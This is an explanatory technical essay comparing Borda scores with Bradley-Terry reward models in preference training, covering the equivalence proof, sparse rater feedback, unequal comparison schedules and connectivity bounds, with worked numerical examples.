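# Borda scores and Bradley-Terry reward models when each rater gives few comparisons

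## Raters, pairwise comparisons and two ways to score responses

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. The model has already learned to predict text, and developers now use human choices between pairs of responses to steer what it writes. People called raters each read a prompt and two candidate responses and pick the better one. Raters often disagree, and the developer has to turn thousands of their picks into something a computer can optimise, usually one number per response. The common method is to fit a Bradley-Terry reward model, based on a 1952 statistical paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. An older and simpler method comes from voting theory and is named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. It gives each response a Borda score, which is the chance that the response beats a rival drawn at random.

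Suppose a company has one prompt, three candidate answers and 1,000 raters. Each rater sees two of the answers, chosen at random, and picks one. To train a model on these 1,000 choices, the company could count each answer's wins or fit a Bradley-Terry model. Does the method change which answer the training favours, and if so, which method is more trustworthy when each rater has made only one comparison?

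Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that, in practice, developers typically do not record who gave which judgement, so the usable feedback from one person can be as little as a single bit.

### From choices to a trained model

The usual form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) break it into three steps in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Raters choose between paired outputs. Developers then fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, to match those choices as closely as possible. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model (the "policy") towards responses with high numbers, normally with a penalty for straying far from the starting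 model. The training signal is whatever updates the language model in that last step, either a number per response or a preference per pair.

As Conitzer and colleagues explain, the fitting step assumes that a true reward exists and that raters' choices reflect it, apart from noise. It therefore treats disagreement between raters as error. If people want different things, the fit still produces a single reward function. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe this function in *Distortion of AI Alignment* as the utility of a "mythical user", an imaginary person whose tastes best explain everybody's choices.

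Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in their survey of this literature, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that a reward model must also generalize from judged responses to new ones, from the collected prompts to other prompts, and from the sampled raters to a wider population. The definitions are easier to see if we set this generalization aside and consider one prompt and a fixed list of m responses.

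### What the two methods compute

Both scoring methods start from the preference probability P(y over z), the share of the rater population that would choose response y over response z. P(y over z) and P(z over y) add to 1. A value of 0.7 may mean that 70% of raters firmly prefer y, or that every rater picks y 70% of the time. Most methods in the survey by Halpern and colleagues use only these pairwise probabilities, so they treat the two cases alike.

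The Bradley-Terry model gives every response a reward r and ties the preference probability to the difference between two rewards:

P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73 and a gap of 2 about 0.88. Only gaps matter, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. To fit the model, a developer looks for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable, which amounts to minimising a logistic loss. A comparison that y won against z contributes

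log(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

and the total loss is the sum over all comparisons. With equal rewards the contribution is 0.69. If the winner's reward is 2 higher it falls to 0.13, and if the winner's reward is 2 lower it climbs to 2.13, so confident mistakes cost the most.

The Borda score of a response y is the average of P(y over z) over rivals z from a stated distribution, or equivalently the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers y to a randomly drawn rival. It assumes no model of how people choose. The distribution is part of the definition because any response scores higher against weaker rivals. Halpern and colleagues draw the rival from the distribution that produced the candidates, while Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, draw it uniformly from the list. Some authors, including Shah and Wainwright (2015) in *Simple,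 Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, also compare a response with itself and count that as half a win. This moves every score towards one half by the same factor, so the order does not change.

A dataset of comparisons gives each response's win fraction, which is the number of comparisons it won divided by the number in which it appeared. The Borda score can't be observed directly. Gölz and colleagues call the win fraction the normalised Borda score, but the two should have separate names because the win fraction estimates the Borda score only if both the rival responses and the raters were chosen at random. A response compared mostly with weak rivals will have a high win fraction but may have a mediocre Borda score.

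Voting theory also has measures based on majorities. A Condorcet winner is a response y that a majority prefers to each other response z, so P(y over z) exceeds 0.5 for every z. The Copeland score is the number of rivals a response beats by majority, so a 51% win counts the same as a 99% win. Some writers use the name "Copeland" loosely. Shah and Wainwright apply it to a plain count of won comparisons, which is a Borda-type score, and the Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* uses "soft Copeland score" as a synonym for the Borda score.

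### An example in which the majority's favourite loses

Suppose 51% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 49% rank them B, C, A. Only the first group prefers A to B or A to C, so both preference probabilities are 0.51. All raters prefer B to C.

| Response | against A | against B | against C | Borda score | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.510 | 2 |
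| B | 0.49 | – | 1.00 | 0.745 | 1 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.00 | – | 0.245 | 0 |

The Borda score here is a response's average win rate against its two rivals, so B scores (0.49 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.745. A is the Condorcet winner because it narrowly beats both B and C. B has a much higher Borda score than A because it loses only narrowly to A and every rater prefers it to C. Every rater ranks B first or second, whereas nearly half rank A last.

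No set of Bradley-Terry rewards reproduces this table. A probability of 0.51 corresponds to a reward gap of 0.04, so A's reward would have to be 0.04 above both B's and C's. B and C would then have equal rewards, and the model would predict a 50–50 split between them, but nobody prefers C to B. A fitted model can therefore only approximate the table. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that its ranking is the Borda ranking when it has a free reward for each response and is fitted to unlimited comparisons of uniformly drawn pairs.

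This can happen with a wider margin. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), two people out of five rank the colours red, green, blue and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the others by three votes to two. But across the five rankings, red has seven pairwise wins, blue six and green two, so Borda picks red over the first choice of 60% of the group. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this a failure and argue that a trained model should return blue. Halpern and colleagues interpret Borda more sympathetically, as favouring a compromise that no subgroup strongly opposes, but also note the common criticism that such a rule can reward blandness.

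Sometimes there is no majority favourite to overrule. Conitzer and colleagues describe 23 voters ranking three options: four rank them A, B, C, four A, C, B, nine B, C, A, four C, A, B and two C, B, A. The majority preferences form a cycle, since twelve voters prefer A to B, thirteen prefer B to C and fifteen prefer C to A. Each option beats exactly one other, so the Copeland scores tie. The Borda scores are 0.54 for C, 0.52 for B and 0.43 for A. Two other established voting rules give different rankings: instant runoff ranks the options A, B, C, and ranked pairs ranks them B, C, A. One way to handle such cycles is a maximal lottery, a probability mix of responses that no other mix beats on average.

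### Why points on a ballot are win rates

In Borda's own procedure, each voter ranked every candidate. With m candidates, a voter's favourite gets m − 1 points, the next gets m − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. The candidate with the most total points wins. This looks different from a win rate against random rivals.

The Borda count equals the Borda score, up to scale, when rivals are drawn uniformly. A response in position p on a ballot of m responses earns m − p points, one for each response ranked below it. This is the number of pairwise contests it would win if that voter judged all of them, so adding the points over ballots counts its wins across all voters. One can sum voter by voter, counting rivals beaten, or rival by rival, counting voters who prefer the response, and Stanford's definition of the Borda count gives both sums. Dividing the total by the number of voters and by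 the m − 1 rivals gives the average of P(y over z), which is the Borda score. In the running example, 100 raters in the stated proportions would give A 102 points, B 149 and C 49. Dividing these by 200 gives the scores in the table.

In *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates*, Bentert and Skowron (2019) study elections in which each voter ranks only a small random subset of the candidates. With subsets of two, a voter who would place a response in position p out of m prefers it to a random other response with probability (m − p) / (m − 1). If each win earns one point, the response's expected score from that comparison is its Borda points from that voter, m − p, divided by m − 1. The company can therefore estimate Borda scores from its 1,000 single choices without asking anyone to fill in a full ballot.

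They also prove that Borda is the only positional rule (one that gives fixed points for each place on the ballot) that random pairs can recover in this way. If a candidate gets a points for winning a pair and b for losing it, the expected award for position p among m candidates is (a(m − p) + b(p − 1)) / (m − 1). This changes by the same amount with each step down the ballot, which is the defining property of Borda. Plurality voting gives points only for first place, so with three or more candidates its steps are unequal and no choice of a and b can reproduce it.

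If the 1,000 people come from the population in the running example, each answer will appear in about 667 comparisons. B should win about 497 of its comparisons, A about 340 and C about 163.

### Three kinds of scarcity

"Sparse feedback" can mean several things that need different remedies. If n raters each give d comparisons among m responses, there are n × d comparisons in total. Each comparison involves two responses, so a response appears in 2nd / m comparisons on average.

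| Design | n | d | m | Comparisons in total | Appearances per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opening scene | 1,000 | 1 | 3 | 1,000 | 667 |
| Same people, many responses | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 1,000 | 4 |
| A small panel | 20 | 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A pilot | 30 | 1 | 3 | 30 | 20 |

A small d, meaning few comparisons per rater, limits what we can learn about individuals. With d = 1, the data don't show whether the people who chose A over B would also choose A over C. Asking another million people one question each would let us estimate every preference probability precisely, but it still wouldn't show this. The small panel in the table provides much more information about each member, but its twenty members may be a poor sample of everybody else. Both designs use 1,000 judgements. Real datasets also differ in how many raters they have. According to *MixDPO* (2026), 3,196 people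 supplied the judgements in the Community Alignment dataset, and only about 115 supplied those in Anthropic's HH.

A shortage of comparisons per response is a separate problem, and it can occur with any d. In the second row of the table, each response appears about four times, so its win fraction will almost always be 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1. Single pairs can also have too few comparisons. *Whose Gold?* (2026) contrasts two datasets: MultiPref has four judgements for each of its 10,461 pairs, whereas in PRISM no two people judge the same item, so disagreement cannot be measured directly. Even the opening example has too few comparisons for some purposes. About 333 people compare A with B, so a share of 51% has a standard error of nearly three percentage points. In roughly one run in three, the sample would show B ahead and the Condorcet winner would be missed. Sampling error would be very unlikely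 to hide the 23.5-point gap between the Borda scores of A and B.

A limited annotation budget can leave few comparisons in total. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) addresses this problem through the selection of pairs. With virtually unlimited annotation, a method combining Borda and Copeland ideas gave better rankings than random pairs did; with a tight budget, a different scheme, Swiss InfoGain, made better use of each judgement. Selecting pairs carefully does not solve the problem of a small d, and because opponents are no longer random, a raw win fraction from such data may no longer estimate the Borda score.

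### What "better" could mean

In the running example, whether B or A is the right answer depends on what the score is for. Researchers have used three different standards to measure success.

One is closeness to a true order of quality. Shah and Wainwright write about recovering an unknown order from noisy comparisons, as one might rank football teams from match results. Their formal target is the order of the Borda scores, which counting wins estimates directly, but they show that this order matches the order of underlying quality in the Bradley-Terry model and in a wider class of models. The wider class requires only that a better item do at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. The running example is outside this class. A cannot be better than B, because A does worse against C, and B cannot be better than A, because B loses to A head to head. Two groups of people want different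 things in that example, so there is no true order to recover.

Average utility can be used to compare responses even when people disagree about them. Gölz and colleagues give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and average these over the population. They judge a method by its distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average the method achieves. Rankings alone do not determine which response has the highest average utility. Suppose the 51% value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and the 49% value B at 1, C at 0.1 and A at 0. Then B, the Borda winner, is much the better choice, averaging 0.95 against 0.51 for A. If B's utility is instead 0.1 for the first group and 0.2 for the second, every ranking stays the same, but B averages only 0.15, so A, the Condorcet winner, is the better choice.

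Borda and majority voting can also both be wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and mildly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The information is so valuable to the poorer minority that including it makes users better off on average. With only two options, Borda and majority voting agree, and here both favour leaving the information out.

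The last standard is the behaviour of the trained policy. Halpern and colleagues insist on it because a reward model with attractive properties as a voting rule need not produce a policy that shares them. Training depends on the sizes of the reward gaps as well as their order. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak, even a small gap between two responses can shift a large share of the policy's probability from one to the other, so an error that looks minor in a ranking may become conspicuous in the model's output.

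## When Bradley-Terry and Borda give the same ranking

The Bradley-Terry fit gives the same ranking as Borda in the running example. Under the same conditions, it does so for any set of preference probabilities, including those that no Bradley-Terry model could produce. The proof here, which follows Halpern and colleagues, uses one derivative and one fact about the logistic function, and it shows exactly what the result depends on.

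### From the loss to the ranking

Take one prompt and a list of m responses. For each comparison, the developer draws two responses independently from the same distribution D, so response z comes up with probability D(z) on each draw. With unlimited comparisons, the average Bradley-Terry loss is

L(r) = − Σ D(y) D(z) P(y over z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))

The sum runs over all ordered pairs, and σ is the logistic function.

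Consider a single pair, y and z, and write t for the reward gap r(y) − r(z). In a share P(y over z) of their comparisons y wins, and each of these adds −log σ(t) to the loss. In the others z wins, and each adds −log σ(−t). The derivative of the pair's average loss with respect to t is

−P(y over z) (1 − σ(t)) + (1 − P(y over z)) σ(t) = σ(t) − P(y over z)

For a pair y and z, the slope of the loss with respect to y's reward is y's predicted win rate minus its actual one. If the model predicts that y beats z 70% of the time and y really wins 60%, the slope is 0.1, so lowering y's reward a little reduces the loss.

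But r(y) also affects every other pair that contains y. Adding up the slopes, each weighted by how often its pair comes up, gives

∂L/∂r(y) = D(y) Σ D(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)]

where the sum now runs over z. At a minimum this derivative is zero for every response. Dividing by D(y) and rearranging leaves

Σ D(z) P(y over z) = Σ D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is the Borda score of y, and the right side is the average win rate that the model predicts for y against the same rivals. At the minimum, the two are equal for every response.

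Let f(t) = Σ D(z) σ(t − r(z)) be the average win rate the model would predict for a response with reward t. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so f is too. By the equation above, the Borda score of each response y is f(r(y)), with the same f for every response. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The sums include a half-win for each response against itself. Including it doesn't affect the ranking when D is uniform, but when D is uneven the Borda score should include it by definition, because dropping it and rescaling could swap two responses with similar scores.

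### The model fits averages, so it can get a contest wrong

In the running example, the fitted rewards have to match Borda scores of 0.745 for B, 0.510 for A and 0.245 for C. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the loss is convex, so any rewards that make all its derivatives zero minimize it. If we fix A's reward at 0, B's reward is 0.71 and C's is −0.80.

| Contest | Raters who choose the first answer | Bradley-Terry prediction | Error in percentage points |
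|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 51% | 33% | −18 |
| B over C | 100% | 82% | −18 |
| C over A | 49% | 31% | −18 |

The model predicts individual contests poorly. It predicts that A loses to B two times in three, when A in fact wins slightly more than half the time. But each option's average predicted win rate exactly matches its true Borda score. A's predicted rates of 33% against B and 69% against C average to 51%. B's rates of 67% against A and 82% against C average to 74.5%, and C's rates of 31% against A and 18% against B average to 24.5%.

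The three errors are the same size because the errors for each answer must cancel. If the model understates A's wins over B by 18 points, it must overstate A's wins over C by 18 points. That means it understates C's wins over A by 18 points, so it must overstate C's wins over B by the same amount. With three answers, the part of the data that the fitted rewards cannot represent is always a cycle of this kind.

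The unrestricted fit predicts the A–B contest badly because giving B a higher reward than A reduces the total loss on the other two contests by more than it increases the loss on this one. Its loss on the A–B contest is 0.76, worse than the 0.69 from treating the contest as a coin toss, but its average loss per comparison is 0.575. If we force A and B to have equal rewards and choose C's reward as well as possible, the average loss rises to 0.602.

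A developer could easily miss the reversal. Developers usually test a reward model by measuring how often it gives the higher reward to the response a rater chose. If pairs are drawn uniformly, the fitted model here would agree with 66.7% of choices, and a model that ranked the answers A, B, C, in line with every majority, would agree with 67.3%.

### What each condition does in the proof

The derivation requires both responses in a pair to come from the same distribution, because the function f relating reward to average win rate must be the same for every response. If y were compared mostly with weak responses and z mostly with strong ones, each would have its own function, and a higher average win rate would no longer guarantee a higher reward. Pairs are often sampled unequally in practice, so that case needs separate treatment.

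Each response also needs a reward that can be adjusted independently, so that we can set the derivative to zero for one response at a time. In a neural network, the same weights produce the rewards of many responses, so training can only bring certain combinations of these derivatives to zero, and the averages for individual responses may not match.

When the population's preference probabilities are known, the left side of the equation is the true Borda score. With a finite dataset, the left side contains observed wins instead, so any resulting ranking is based on the sample.

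The last condition is that the loss reaches its minimum at finite rewards. If every rater prefers y to everything else, raising y's reward always reduces the loss, and the derivative never reaches zero. The usual test, which comes from a 1957 paper by Lester Ford and is restated in *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023), is that however the items are split into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. The running example passes, even though no rater prefers C to B, because some raters prefer A to B, some prefer B to C and some prefer C to A. Without the 49% of raters who put A last, it would fail, because all the remaining raters rank the answers A, B, C, and the reward gaps would grow without limit.

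Sparse data makes it likely that some response has no finite Bradley-Terry reward. A response with an even chance of winning each of its four comparisons wins all four one time in sixteen, and then has no finite reward. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* uses graph theory to analyse such datasets, in which some estimated win probabilities are 0 or 1.

A common remedy is to add a penalty on large rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a term proportional to the sum of squared rewards, which guarantees a unique minimum, and their version of the theorem covers this case as well. With uniformly drawn pairs, the condition at the minimum becomes

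Borda score of y = f(r(y)) + c × r(y)

where c is a positive constant that depends on the strength of the penalty. The predicted averages no longer match the actual ones, because the penalty pulls rewards towards zero. But the right side still increases with r(y), so the order remains the Borda order.

### With equal numbers of comparisons, the match is exact

The theorem has a version for finite data that doesn't involve population probabilities. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, ranking responses by their fitted Bradley-Terry rewards gives the same order as counting their wins. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves this for leaderboards that rank AI models by users' votes between pairs of models.

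Say there are s comparisons of every pair. Setting the derivative to zero now gives

(wins of y) / s = Σ σ(r(y) − r(z))

with the sum over all rivals z. Suppose the fit gives y a higher reward than z. Then y has a higher predicted win rate than z against every third response, and a predicted win rate above one half against z itself. All these differences favour y, so its predicted total is higher. Since predicted totals equal actual totals, y must also have won more comparisons.

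In a balanced design, the two methods give the same ranking, and so are equally accurate, for every sample that has a finite fit, however small or unlucky. For example, 30 raters in a pilot study might each make one comparison, with ten comparisons for each of the three pairs. B would win all ten against C, since no rater prefers C to B. If A happens to win seven of its ten comparisons against each rival, then A has 14 wins, B has 13 and C has 3. Counting wins puts A first, contrary to the Borda scores in the population. A Bradley-Terry fit also puts A first, because it has no further information that could correct the sampling error.

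This result also doesn't depend on how many comparisons each rater supplied, because neither the loss nor the win counts depend on who made each judgement. Thirty people making one comparison each would produce the same rewards and ranking as three people making ten each if their pooled choices were the same.

Comparing every pair equally often is practical only for short lists, however. A list of 500 responses contains 124,750 pairs. If 1,000 raters make one comparison each, more than 99% of those pairs will have no comparisons, so the equivalence for equal counts cannot be applied to the sample. Drawing pairs at random makes the counts equal on average, and the population theorem describes what happens as the data grow, but the two rankings may still differ in a small dataset.

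### Other models and other fitting methods

The link to Borda scores depends on the logistic function in particular. Suppose the probability that y beats z is F(t) for some other increasing function F of the reward gap t. The slope for one pair is then

[F′(t) / (F(t) (1 − F(t)))] × (F(t) − P(y over z))

For the logistic function, the expression in square brackets is always 1, so the unweighted errors must cancel at the minimum. In the model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, F is the cumulative normal distribution. The bracketed expression is then larger for lopsided contests, so the errors must cancel after being weighted by it. Matching the weighted averages does not in general match the Borda scores. Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber showed in 1963 that, among models based on differences in strength, only the logistic one always gives the same ranking by maximum likelihood as by total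 wins, as Glickman (2013) explains in his *Introductory note to 1928*.

The last step of the proof also requires F to be strictly increasing. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) describes a variant that fits F to the data and allows it to have flat stretches. Two items with different rewards can then have identical predicted win rates. The paper therefore recommends ranking items by the sum of their predicted win rates instead of by their rewards.

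Whether the two rankings agree also depends on the fitting method. Some statisticians estimate Bradley-Terry strengths with a spectral method, which treats the comparisons as a random walk among responses. Each step picks a random rival to the current response and moves to it with the probability that the rival would win. A response's score is the share of time the walk spends on it in the long run. If the Bradley-Terry model is exactly true, these scores give the same ranking as Borda. Otherwise they may not, even when the developer knows the preference probability for every pair.

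For example, suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 82% of the time. The Borda scores are 0.61 for B, 0.60 for A and 0.29 for C, so a maximum-likelihood fit puts B first. The random walk spends 43% of its time on A, 40% on B and 17% on C, so the spectral method puts A first. The rankings differ because wins over strong rivals count for more in the random walk, and most of B's Borda score comes from its wins over C, the weakest of the three.

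Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, show that Borda and spectral rankings can disagree with less misfit to the Bradley-Terry model as the number of items, m, grows. They construct cases in which one response has a higher Borda score than another by a constant margin but ranks below it in the spectral ordering, even as the distance from a true Bradley-Terry model shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. So the claim that "Bradley-Terry is Borda" applies to maximum-likelihood fitting, which the standard reward-model loss does, but not to every method that uses the Bradley-Terry formula.

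### From chess tournaments to preference training

The result is older than the name "Bradley-Terry". Ernst Zermelo's *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*, published in German in 1929 and in English translation in 2001, begins with the usual chess tournament of his day. Each player met every other player a fixed number of times, normally twice, and the number of games won decided the ranking. Zermelo was mainly interested in tournaments where some pairs had played more games than others, which makes win counts unfair.

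Zermelo gave each player a strength u, set the chance that player r beats player s at u(r) / (u(r) + u(s)), and looked for the strengths that made the results most probable. This is the Bradley-Terry model, with the reward equal to the logarithm of the strength. According to Glickman, Zermelo also proved that in a balanced tournament with a finite solution, the fitted strengths rank the players in the same order as their total scores. Ranking by total score was the traditional method, and it was fair in balanced tournaments. For tournaments without a finite solution, Zermelo worked out how to divide the players into groups and fit each group separately.

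Zermelo's paper remained unknown until others had rediscovered its methods and results decades later, according to the preface to his *Collected Works* (2013). Bradley and Terry arrived at the same model in 1952, and Ford derived the ranking result again in 1957, apparently without knowing of either earlier paper.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation between actual and predicted averages through all three of these papers and two later ones. They note that these writers assumed a Bradley-Terry model had generated the win probabilities. Under that assumption the equivalence is not very surprising, because stronger players win more often against the same opponents. The proof doesn't use the assumption, though, and preference training needs the more general result because raters may want different things. There may then be no underlying strength to estimate, yet the fit still produces a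 definite ranking. Halpern and colleagues credit *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) with the statement closest to the modern one. Siththaranjan and colleagues then restated it for preference training, where the disagreement between raters is hidden from the reward model.

### A choice of scale

Under these conditions, a developer who only needs an order can use either Borda or maximum-likelihood Bradley-Terry, because they give the same ranking. Any objection to one ranking also applies to the other. In the running example, anyone who thinks A should win because most raters prefer it to each alternative has to reject both rankings.

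When the rankings agree, the only choice left is between scales. A Borda score is a probability, so it stays between 0 and 1, while rewards have no upper or lower limit. In the running example, the gaps between responses are in almost the same proportion on both scales. The Borda gaps are 0.235 between B and A and 0.265 between A and C, and the corresponding reward gaps are 0.71 and 0.80.

The scales diverge when raters nearly agree. With only two responses, if 99% of raters prefer y, its Borda score against the other response is 0.99 and the reward gap is 4.6. If 99.9% prefer it, the Borda score rises by less than 0.01, but the reward gap rises to 6.9. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes a passage from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper in which they prefer the logarithmic scale for judging how far apart two items are.

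Whether the scale matters depends on how training uses the scores. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that RLHF without any penalty for moving away from the starting model ends up always choosing the response with the highest Borda score. Only the order of the scores matters in that case, so either scale leads to the same policy. With the usual penalty, the sizes of the gaps between scores matter too, so training on the two scales can produce different policies from the same ranking.

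## When responses face different opponents

Bradley-Terry and Borda give the same ranking when every response faces the same mix of opponents. Developers often break that condition. They may compare a model's answers mostly with each other, match responses of similar strength, or pair the best of several samples with a worse one. Some responses then face harder opponents than others, and the two methods can give opposite rankings even with unlimited data. Random pairing also gives some responses harder opponents, but those differences shrink as comparisons accumulate.

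This problem arises when a response's opponents depend on which response it is. Sampling some responses more often than others does not cause it by itself. Gölz and colleagues prove that if the developer draws both members of each pair independently from one distribution, the win fraction converges to the Borda score against that distribution.

### Four responses with different schedules

Suppose a Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly, and four responses, T, S, W and V, have true rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1. T and S come from a strong language model, and W and V from a weak one. The developer mostly compares responses from the same model. Of 1,900 comparisons, 900 are between T and S, 900 between W and V, and 100 between S and W. So 90% of S's comparisons are with T and 10% with W, while 90% of W's are with V and 10% with S.

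| Response | True reward | Expected wins | Win fraction | Borda score against all three rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2 | 658 of 900 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| S | 1 | 315 of 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| W | 0 | 685 of 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| V | −1 | 242 of 900 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

S beats T 27% of the time and W 73% of the time, so its win fraction is 0.9 × 0.27 + 0.1 × 0.73, or about 0.32. W gets about 0.68 by the same arithmetic, because most of its comparisons are against V, which it usually beats. Counting wins therefore ranks W far above S, although 73% of raters prefer S to W. More data of this kind would only make the developer more confident in the wrong order.

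A Bradley-Terry fit gets the order right. With unequal numbers of comparisons, the condition at the minimum becomes

wins of y = Σ n(y, z) σ(r(y) − r(z))

where n(y, z) is the number of comparisons between y and z, and the sum runs over rivals. The fitted rewards have to predict each response's wins against the opponents it actually met. A response with a reward of 0.5 would win about 23% of its comparisons on S's schedule and 77% on W's, so the same reward can go with very different win fractions.

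The fit is easy to calculate here because the comparisons form a chain, so each reward gap is the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses in one pair: log(658/242) for T over S, log(73/27) for S over W, and log(658/242) for W over V. All three are about 1, so adding them up recovers the true rewards, apart from an arbitrary constant. The fitted model predicts that T would beat V 95% of the time, although no rater has compared them. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that counting methods such as Borda don't use these indirect comparisons.

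### The adjustment depends on the model

Adding up gaps along a chain gives the right answer only if the Bradley-Terry model holds for the pairs nobody has compared. In the example, the model implies that 88% of raters would prefer S to V, and 88% would prefer T to W. Suppose the true figure is 47% in both cases. Raters who each have a consistent ranking could produce these figures along with the three observed ones. The Borda scores would then be 0.51 for W and 0.49 for S. The developer's data would be the same, and the Bradley-Terry fit would still put S one unit above W.

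The running example has the same problem. If raters compare A with B and A with C, but never B with C, then A wins 51% of the comparisons in each pair. The fit gives B and C equal rewards, even though every rater prefers B to C. (Their win fractions are equal too.)

Fang and colleagues explain the limitation by counting parameters. A list of m responses has m(m − 1)/2 preference probabilities, but a Bradley-Terry model has only m − 1 free rewards. Having fewer parameters makes it possible to rank a long list from a few thousand comparisons, but it also means that an error in one part of the chain of comparisons affects the model's comparisons elsewhere.

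### A fit weighted by how often raters compare each pair

When no rewards can reproduce the preferences, the fitted rewards depend on which pairs the developer chose to compare. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) make this precise in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They show that, for a single prompt, the average Bradley-Terry loss equals

constant + Σ q(y, z) × KL(P(y over z), σ(r(y) − r(z)))

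Here q(y, z) is the share of comparisons that involve the pair, and each pair appears once in the sum. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the predicted probability equals the actual one. Training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real preferences (a projection), giving more weight to pairs that are compared more often. If some set of rewards fits every compared pair exactly, the weights do not affect the result.

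In the running example, changing how often each pair is compared changes the fit, even though the raters' opinions stay the same. With all three pairs compared equally often, the fit gave A a 33% chance of beating B instead of the true 51%. If 80% of comparisons are between A and B, with 10% for each of the other pairs, the prediction rises to 48%. At 94%, with 3% for each of the other pairs, it is just over 50%, and A replaces B in first place.

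Pukdee and colleagues checked the projection result on simulated data. They built two sets of preferences with the same best-fitting rewards, only one of which followed a Bradley-Terry model, and trained on between 128 and 131,072 comparisons from each. The learned rewards approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the preferences that followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for those that didn't. Some of the 6.6-point error would remain with any amount of data.

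They also show that the fit is guaranteed to be exact if, for a given prompt, the winning and losing responses are independent. A response's reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of how often it appears as a winner to how often it appears as a loser. In a large pool of responses, counting wins would give the same order. A dataset badly violates this condition if each preferred response is an edit of the rejected one. But the condition isn't necessary. The model is exactly true in the four-response example, even though T beats only S.

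### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues find that the number of comparisons a Bradley-Terry fit needs depends on the margin and the connectivity. The margin is the true reward gap between two responses. If the gap is wide, a moderate estimation error can leave its sign unchanged. Connectivity measures how strongly the comparisons link the responses.

Connectivity is the smallest value of a ratio over all pairs of reward functions the model could learn. The numerator is the average squared difference between the two functions' reward gaps on the compared pairs. The denominator is the variance, across the test responses, of the difference between the two functions. If connectivity is low, two reward functions can imply almost the same reward gaps on the training comparisons and still disagree badly about the test responses.

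In the four-response example, raising the rewards of T and S by 1 and lowering those of W and V by 1 would leave the gaps within each model's answers unchanged. Only the comparisons between S and W, about 5% of the total, could reveal the change. For a fixed list, connectivity is m times the Fiedler value of the comparison graph, a standard quantity in graph theory. Connectivity is 0.20 here, compared with 2.67 if raters compared all six pairs equally often. Pukdee and colleagues' bound on the squared error of the reward gaps is inversely proportional to connectivity, so the guarantee is about 13 times weaker for this design.

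Their bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs that the fit puts in the right order, combines the two properties:

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a gap of at least k) − constant × complexity / (k² × connectivity)

This holds with high probability for any positive k, provided the true rewards are among those the model can learn. The complexity term reflects how flexible the reward model is and shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.

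The experiments are broadly consistent with this. In simulations with 16 items and a small neural network, spreading the true rewards out evenly without changing their order raised accuracy, especially when there were few comparisons. The researchers then varied the losing responses from very weak to very strong. At both extremes, connectivity fell from about 3.3 to below 0.04 and accuracy was poor. But high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, and choosing the losing responses to maximise connectivity helped only when the reward gaps were already large.

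Simple reward models were also trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, then all tested on UltraFeedback, a set of general instruction-following comparisons. Another reward model supplied the test labels.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
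| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margins, which is weak evidence that connectivity matters, because the four datasets also differ in many other ways. PKU-SafeRLHF also did no worse than HH-RLHF, although its margins and connectivity are both lower.

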